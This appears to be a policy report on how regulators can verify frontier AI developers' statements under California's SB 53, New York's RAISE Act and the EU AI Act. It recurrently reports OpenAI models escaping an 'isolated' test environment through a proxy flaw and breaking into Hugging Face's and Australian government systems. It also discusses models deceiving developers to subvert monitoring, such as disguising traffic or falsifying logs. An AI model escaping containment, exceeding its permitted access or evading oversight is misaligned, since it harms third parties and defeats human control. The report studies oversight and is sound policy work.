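# Checking what frontier AI developers tell governments: legal powers, technical capacity and penalties

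## What developers report about themselves and what checking it involves

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, which specialists call frontier models, and governments learn most of what they know about these systems from the companies themselves. Developers publish safety frameworks and model reports, notify agencies of incidents and answer officials' questions. Much of this began voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act made part of it compulsory in August 2025. California followed with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, and New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A self-report is a statement a developer makes to the public or an agency about its own training, safeguards or incidents. To check one, an official has to compare it with evidence that the developer did not select for the purpose.

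OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, stated on 21 July 2026 that it tests its models in an isolated environment. It did so in a notice about models that had got out of such an environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI also assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

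A developer that calls a test environment "isolated" is making a claim about its network routes. OpenAI's environment had one intended opening, an internal proxy server that fetched software packages for the models to install. To check whether the environment was isolated, an official would need a list of every such opening, the network settings on the days of the test, and the record of outgoing connections. The connection record is better evidence than the settings, which might have misled a careful reviewer because the models got out through a flaw in the proxy that nobody had known about.

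The claim "we monitor our tests" is harder to check. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation need not stop. Whether the claim is true in such a case depends on what a reasonable reader would take it to mean. To judge that, an official would need the alert log and an account from the staff on call, and OpenAI held both.

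### Claims about training, safeguards and incidents

Developers' claims about training cover how much computing they used, when training started, which data they used and which earlier model they built on. The computing cluster's usage records, chip inventory and bills can confirm the amount of computing. Total operations equal the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times the operations each chip sustains per second. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would take about 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, the figure above which SB 53 applies. Anyone who knows the number of chips and the dates can therefore catch a gross understatement without seeing the model. A small understatement is much harder to catch, because the sustained speed depends on how well the company's software keeps the chips busy, and the company measures that speed itself. The developer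 holds nearly all of this evidence. If it rents its machines, the cloud provider also has usage records and invoices. For training data, outsiders have at most the contracts for whatever the developer bought.

Claims about safeguards cover the filters that block dangerous requests, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the limits on what a model under test can reach, and the company's compliance with its own published framework. Outsiders can test some of these claims by sending the public product requests that a filter should block and counting how many get through. They can't test internal safeguards this way. OpenAI ran its July evaluation without the filters that screen risky cyber requests in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, so testing those filters would have revealed nothing about the safeguards around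 the evaluation. Checking internal safeguards requires configuration records, internal test results (including the bad ones), minutes of decisions and interviews with staff, all of which the developer controls.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot justify trust in a frontier developer. Public documents seldom give the precise conditions of an evaluation, and readers cannot tell from them whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding. The paper proposes that outside auditors see the non-public material and publish conclusions, rather than that companies disclose more, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

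Checking an incident report means establishing what happened, how far it went and when the staff found out. Independent evidence is more likely to exist for incidents, because one that reaches another company leaves traces on that company's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source. A victim's records can contradict a report about the harm to that victim, but they are little help with anything that happened elsewhere, and an incident confined to the developer's network produces no outside evidence. California's Attorney General says in his November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of the company's lack of transparency. OpenAI answers that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,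 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives both positions.

What developers report also depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which covers four types of event. Three involve death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A company whose models have broken into someone else's servers could therefore, in some circumstances, accurately report that it has had no critical safety incident.

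### Five levels of authority

Agencies differ in how far they can go behind a self-report. Five levels cover the range, and the test environment serves to compare them.

1. Receive a report. The developer files a document and the agency reads it. Officials learn that the company describes the environment as isolated, and they can compare the description with earlier filings and with the news.
2. Ask a question. Officials request the network settings or the alert log. The developer may refuse.
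3. Compel an answer. The usual instrument in the United States is the investigative subpoena, an agency's binding order, before any lawsuit, to hand over documents or give testimony. Officials can now get the alert log and question the people on call. The company's own staff or lawyers still search the files, though, and officials may not think to demand a record that they do not know exists.
4. Inspect or test. Agency staff examine the systems or run the model themselves. They could try to reach the internet from inside the environment, although a test in November is weak evidence about the state of the network in June.
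5. Order an outside audit. The agency obliges the developer to admit an independent body, which checks the claims with access to non-public information.

The levels rank legal authority, meaning what a body can do if the developer refuses. A government laboratory that tests a model volunteered by its developer has authority only to ask, however good its tests are. The same is true of outside reviewers that a company brings in itself. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, to assess what its models had done. Such reviews can be rigorous, but Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication.

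An ordered audit would still rely partly on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they give. They say an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the top level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

### The agencies

Seven public bodies do most of the work, or could do it:

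- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries under SB 53.
- California's Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, is the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53.
- New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will house the office that administers the RAISE Act and can write rules under it.
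- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices across the United States, and its form of investigative subpoena is the civil investigative demand.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under agreements with their developers.
- The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
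- The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models to which developers give it access, and no statute entitles it to demand one.

The AI Office has the widest formal powers of the seven. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to require documents and information, to evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, with access that includes source code, and to require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Each of these powers is backed by fines. Christoph also describes the office as significantly under-resourced.

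### Penalties and powers to investigate

SB 53 penalizes false statements by frontier developers but provides few means of discovering them. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made reasonably and in good faith. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the law gives it no power to demand further documents, enter premises or test a model. The law also gives the Attorney General no subpoena power. His investigative subpoena to OpenAI, announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), relied on authority he has outside SB 53.

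Leaving independent audits out of California's SB 53 was a political choice. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits by independent assessors. SB 53, its successor, dropped that requirement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the result as a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control. Newsom has since moved back towards the earlier bill. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations, which are still only proposals, to oblige companies to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

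CAISI or the UK institute might find that a safeguard fails after its developer said it works, but neither could fine the company for the incorrect statement.

The two powers depend on each other for their effect. When the size of a penalty is fixed, how well it deters false statements depends mostly on the chance of detection. If a company expects a false statement to be discovered one time in twenty, a maximum penalty of $1 million amounts to an expected cost of $50,000. Every company that SB 53 can fine has revenue above $500 million. Lawsuits under other statutes and the loss of customers may matter far more to a company than the fine, but they also follow only if somebody discovers the falsehood.

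### Which companies the laws cover

Laws on frontier AI apply to companies above a certain size, usually measured by the computing used in training and by yearly revenue. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties, mainly to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

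New York now uses the same two figures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature first defined large developers by their spending on computing, then replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. Firms that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models fall outside the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

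The European threshold is ten times lower and does not depend on revenue. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. Its provider then has heavier duties, though it may try to rebut the presumption. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

Whether reporting duties apply depends on more than size. The AI Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the European market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the possibility that Europe's reporting rules do not cover the model that carried out most of the July attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. SB 53 does cover models that a company uses only in-house.

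The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined. In California, a start-up with revenue of $100 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the start-up could break any of these rules without facing that penalty.

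Companies determine for themselves whether they meet the thresholds. Tax filings or audited accounts can confirm the revenue figure, but the computing figure rests mostly on the developer's own records. SB 53 also counts a company that "intends to use" enough computing, which only its internal plans would reveal. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, and its instructions include aiming for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. Under the current definitions, a company that wrongly counts itself below the thresholds files nothing, and an agency that works only from filings would not notice.

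## Finding the reporting duty and the office that receives the report

When an official doubts something a developer has said about itself, the first step is to find the provision that required the statement. That provision sets out what the statement had to cover, who was to receive it and by when. Some statements are not required by any provision. In a public notice, OpenAI described its test environment as isolated, and SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the public about a break-in. If the same description had appeared in OpenAI's frontier AI framework, OpenAI would have had a specific duty to live up to it.

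### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds a chapter to the state's Business and Professions Code, and two sections of that chapter contain the reporting duties. Section 22757.12 covers the documents that developers publish and a confidential summary that they send to the state. Section 22757.13 covers incidents. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is broader than these duties because it also covers voluntary statements.

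A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it secures unreleased model weights, how it uses outside parties to assess risk, and how it manages risk from models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

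Each company decides how much to commit to in its framework. SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to a legislative analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Compliance is much easier to check when the commitments are specific. If a company commits to running dangerous tests on a network with no route to the internet, an official who obtains the network records can compare them with the commitment, and a mismatch is a violation. If the company commits only to appropriate precautions, the same records show little about whether it complied.

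Every frontier developer must also publish a separate transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Most of the required contents are plain facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model.

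"Deploy" here means making a model available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. A model that stays inside the company therefore never triggers a transparency report, however capable it is.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and their reason, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This helps investigators who already have the power to demand documents, because the original should still exist, but the chapter does not entitle any agency to see it.

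### Reports on models used only inside the company

For internal models, SB 53 relies mainly on confidential reporting. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The company may set a different reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments. According to the committee's analysis, legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries to address opponents' objections.

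The company must summarise whatever assessments it has made. The clause does not require it to make any, or specify what a summary must contain. The company's framework partly fills this gap, because it has to describe how the company assesses risk from internal use, and the company must then do what it described. An official reading the summary still cannot see the test results behind it. Outside researchers can't help, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million does not have to send summaries.

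### Which incidents developers must report

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. This does not have to be the Office of Emergency Services.

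SB 53 does not define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. The reporting period might start with the first automated alert or only when staff understand the alert, and in a case like OpenAI's the two could be weeks apart.

The law counts four events as critical safety incidents:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
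2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment and steals data from another company, but nobody is hurt. The clauses on stolen weights and on loss of control would not apply, because both require death or bodily injury.

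Whether the catastrophic-risk clause applies depends on the size of the loss. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An autonomous cyberattack meets the second of these conditions, but on the natural reading it is reportable under this clause only when the property loss passes $1 billion. A fall in share prices does not count towards that sum. Losses from separate break-ins can't be combined, because the threshold applies to a single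 incident. CBS News reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. Each of them would have to reach the threshold by itself.

A theft of credentials that costs the victim a few million dollars is not harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, because the definition describes a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. One could argue for a looser reading, on which any harm from an autonomous cyberattack qualifies, but that strains the text.

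The deception clause doesn't depend on injury or a minimum loss, so it is the clause most likely to require a report of a cyberattack that hurts nobody. It may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because exploiting the flaw in OpenAI's proxy server subverted a control but didn't obviously deceive OpenAI. A model that disguised its network traffic or falsified its logs would be a clearer case of deception.

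SB 53's reporting duty has an exception for evaluations, but it applies only to those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the exception more broadly, with the duty covering only incidents that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack, so a developer in its position could not safely rely on the exception if its models had also deceived it. It would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgement, and the developer is the first to make it.

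The Office of Emergency Services seems to interpret the duty narrowly. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't specify which incidents are reportable.

According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the definition to meet opposition, limiting some types of incident to those that actually result in harm. SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition in its protections for employees who report dangers. There, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident even if the theft causes only property damage, and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. An employee who works on such a theft can therefore fall under the whistleblower rules even when the company has no duty to report it.

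### What the Office of Emergency Services can do with a report

The office accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential online portal, described on the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An incident report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" file an amended report, but the law does not require it to correct the first one.

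One sentence of section 22757.13 sets out the office's duty towards these reports: the office "shall review critical safety incident reports submitted by frontier developers". It may also review reports from members of the public. The law does not define a review, set a deadline for one or require any particular step afterwards. The office has no duty to review the summaries of internal-use risk. The chapter requires it only to provide a way of submitting them and to protect them from unauthorised access.

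Its remaining powers are over the handling of information:

- It may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies.
- It must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none filed so far.
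- It may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated standard then complies with section 22757.13 by doing so, even if the federal standard involves no report to California.

None of these powers lets the office check whether a report is accurate, and the chapter gives the Attorney General no power to do so either. It lets him pass on reports and sue for civil penalties, and requires him to summarise employees' disclosures each year.

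The office can notice from the filings alone that a report omits a required item or conflicts with the developer's published framework. If a developer writes that its model took no data from the victim, the office has no information of its own to check that claim against.

This arrangement also separates the agency that receives reports from the official who can sue over them, the Attorney General. In an earlier draft of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the Attorney General ran the incident-reporting system, but legislators later gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services. The office can presumably forward an incident report to him as an "appropriate state agency", but it does not have to. The clause on forwarding reports does not mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether he would routinely see them.

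### Whether the laws of September 2026 changed these duties

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, and neither appears to have changed SB 53's reporting duties. According to its title in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, SB 813 adds a chapter to the Government Code, and the title does not mention SB 53's chapter of the Business and Professions Code. The other law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. The two laws regulate who may conduct audits but do not require developers to get one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

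CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that one of the recommendations Newsom released in November was to shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. This also suggests that the September laws had not already replaced the 15-day rule. The Legislature was not due back in Sacramento until 7 December.

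Widening the definition of an incident also has considerable support. In September Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. OpenAI wants the law amended to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording fits what happened to Hugging Face much better than the current definition does. The developer would still do the monitoring, and a wider duty to report would not by itself give the Office of Emergency Services any means of checking the reports it receives.

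### New York

After its amendments, New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers will have to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to the new office within the Department of Financial Services. The main difference for incident reports is the shorter deadline of 72 hours. For internal models, New York, like California, requires periodic summaries to the state.

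Large developers must also register with the office, which gives it a list of the companies that accept that the act covers them. California has no such list. The office may be able to use its rule-making power to require more detailed reports, but the act does not set up a programme of state inspection or model testing. Until the office adopts rules, it will be in much the same position as its Californian counterpart when a report looks wrong.

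### The European Union

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission when its general-purpose AI model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or when the provider learns that it will. The notification is due without delay and within two weeks at most. Since companies plan large training runs well in advance, it can fall due before training ends. If a provider fails to notify, for example because it wrongly concludes that the duty doesn't apply, the Commission may still designate the model as posing systemic risk if it finds out some other way.

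Article 55 requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

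A cyberattack without injuries fits this definition more easily than California's, because the Act has no billion-dollar threshold and a theft of personal data could infringe fundamental rights. The Act sets no number of days for the report, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies that sign it five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

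The European rules are weaker on internal models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it has no equivalent of California's quarterly summaries. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that a company's own model falls outside the rules when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal model that attacks a company holding personal data might affect people's rights and so lose this exclusion, but a provider could contest that, and a recital does not create a duty by itself.

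After receiving a report, the AI Office can make a binding request for information or evaluate the model. SB 53 does not give either power to anyone who receives reports under it. The table lists the main reports under the three regimes.

| Report | Recipient | Deadline | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: frontier AI framework | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | No agency has a duty to check it; the Attorney General can sue over a breach |
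| California: transparency report | The public | Before or at deployment | No agency has a duty to check it; the Attorney General can sue a large developer |
| California: summary of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer | No, and the office has no duty to review it |
| California: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | The office must review it but cannot demand records |
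| California: incident with imminent risk to life | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovering the risk | Depends on that authority's own powers |
| New York, from 2027: critical safety incident | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The act provides for no inspection or testing, though the office can write rules |
| New York, from 2027: summary of internal-use risk | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Periodic | As for incident reports |
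| EU: notification of a model with systemic risk | European Commission | Two weeks at most | Yes, by request for information or model evaluation |
| EU: serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes, by request for information or model evaluation |

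## Finding grounds to doubt a report

California's Office of Emergency Services has no evidence of its own to check a developer's report against. An agency usually needs something that contradicts what the company told it before it opens an inquiry. That can come from an employee, another document the company has published, or someone outside the company who saw the effects.

### Employees

An employee can tell an official which records exist. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up. Under section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, a frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or use a contract or company policy to prevent those disclosures. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

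These employees may disclose that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts the public in specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has violated SB 53's chapter on frontier AI. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" it, so they keep their protection if they make an honest and reasonable mistake. They may report to the Attorney General, directly or through the office's whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate.

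Other employees must rely on an older, more general provision, section 1102.5, which protects anyone employed in California who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. SB 53 made this provision much more useful for checking developers, because it turned breaches of a company's own framework into violations of law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, lists what any employee can now report: misleading statements, unreported incidents, departures from the framework and missing transparency reports.

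The difference between the two groups matters when a company has broken no law. A network engineer might know that a test environment has an open route to the internet. If the company's framework promises isolation, she can report the breach whatever her job is. If the company has promised nothing and made no misleading statement about it, she can report it only if she is a covered employee and the danger reaches SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. It is unsettled whether she is covered. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only part of the safety team.

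Contractors are the largest group that SB 53 leaves unprotected. Companies often hire them to look for weaknesses in models by attacking them and to run safety evaluations, so they may know the facts an official needs. LawAI notes that a contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to speak before knowing whether the court would agree. Staff of outside evaluation firms are also unprotected. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, covering contractors and reports of dangers that break no law.

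Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and company officers. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* traces the narrowing to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared for their trade secrets if too many people qualified. The article also claims that, outside a predicted catastrophe, employees are protected only after harm has occurred. The statute doesn't support this. Its definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm, determines which employees are covered but doesn't limit what they may report. They can report a violation of SB 53 whether or not anyone has been hurt.

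Neither provision explicitly protects an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency. LawAI also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

A lawsuit is the strongest remedy for an employee who suffers retaliation. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case is pending and can make the company pay her legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for a false statement under SB 53.

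Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and, at least quarterly, share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. The channel does not alert an agency directly, but it creates dated records of what the company's leaders were told, which would be valuable to an investigator who later obtained them.

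In the European Union, the AI Office has a Whistleblower Tool for securely reporting possible violations of the AI Act. It is open to "people working with" providers of AI systems or general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which seems to include contractors. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report the model's provider through a separate channel. Anyone can use a Complaint Tool, but it covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot sold by the company that made the underlying model. The Commission promises to treat all these reports confidentially. A reporting tool does not itself stop an employer from dismissing someone, so protection has to come from other law.

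An employee may know one team's work and misjudge the rest, and an official still has to confirm what she says from records. If she warns of a danger that breaks no law, officials may not act, because, as LawAI points out, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene.

### Comparing published documents: the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Anyone can compare what a company promised with what it later published. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, did this in February 2026 and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law. The case could have become the law's first test. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation on 10 February, five days after OpenAI published its safety report for the coding model in question, GPT-5.3-Codex.

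OpenAI made the promise in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and lists safeguards for each. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the list includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. Misalignment here means that a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

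OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that the company was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It described the company's monitoring of internal use as asynchronous, meaning that review happens too late to stop a harmful action. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards around internal deployment. If its framework did require those safeguards, the company had come close to admitting that it lacked them.

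OpenAI answered that the framework did not require the safeguards. In a note in the same system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it complied with SB 53.

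The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column next to the list of safeguards, where OpenAI explains the risk that an autonomous model could bypass its controls. One can argue that a safeguard against that risk is needed only when the risk exists, but the column that lists the safeguards contains no such limit. A separate table, on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model reaches High in any of the main risk categories. That supports the Midas Project's reading, although the table presents the report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could say that this requirement also applies only to models capable of it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards.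 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, saw no ambiguity. The plain reading favours the Midas Project, but not so clearly that a court would have to agree.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. Its spokesperson added that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

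The system card contains evidence for both sides. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, yet it took the lack of proof of long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

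An official would also have to confirm that OpenAI had published the Preparedness Framework as its frontier AI framework, because that is the only document SB 53 obliges it to follow. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not settle the matter, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public finding on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, arose from the Hugging Face attack. It rests on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

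That attack did weaken OpenAI's defence for its later models. In July, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models behind it clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). But evidence about models used in July doesn't prove what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

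In September the Midas Project made a second, simpler accusation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had said it would rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, in the Romanian business newspaper Capital, the Midas Project found no such ratings in the system cards for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to publishing the missing assessments. OpenAI denied any violation. It said it had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which remained the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

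An official needs far less technical judgement to check the September accusation, because they only have to see whether the system card includes a rating. But a missing rating does not show that OpenAI never made the assessment. Officials can use published documents to find where a company has contradicted itself or left something out, but not to establish whether a safeguard it describes was actually running. The method also fails where a framework is too vague to contradict or a model is never released outside the company.

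### People outside the company

When a model has entered an organisation's systems, that organisation can hold records that the developer did not write, as Hugging Face did after the July attack.

Officials can also use such records to check the developer's dates. SB 53's 15-day reporting period runs from discovery, and usually only the developer knows when that was. If a victim wrote to the company on 1 August about an intrusion, the company could hardly claim to have discovered it on 20 August. To measure a delay, an official needs four dates: when the event happened, when the developer discovered it, when it told a government, and when the public learned of it. A long gap between the event and its discovery suggests poor monitoring, while a long gap between discovery and the report suggests that the company was slow to report or believed it had no duty to.

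The Australian case shows why it matters when a developer discovers an incident and when it tells the government. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state filed its complaint on 16 November, 139 to 168 days after the access, so the public learned of it at most 168 days after it happened, and perhaps much sooner. That figure does not measure how long OpenAI kept quiet, which depends on when it discovered the access and when it told the Australian government. If OpenAI had known by 30 June and California's 15-day rule had applied, its report would have been due by 15 July, 124 days before the lawsuit. The rule may well not have applied, because a theft of data that injures nobody falls outside most of SB 53's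 definition of an incident.

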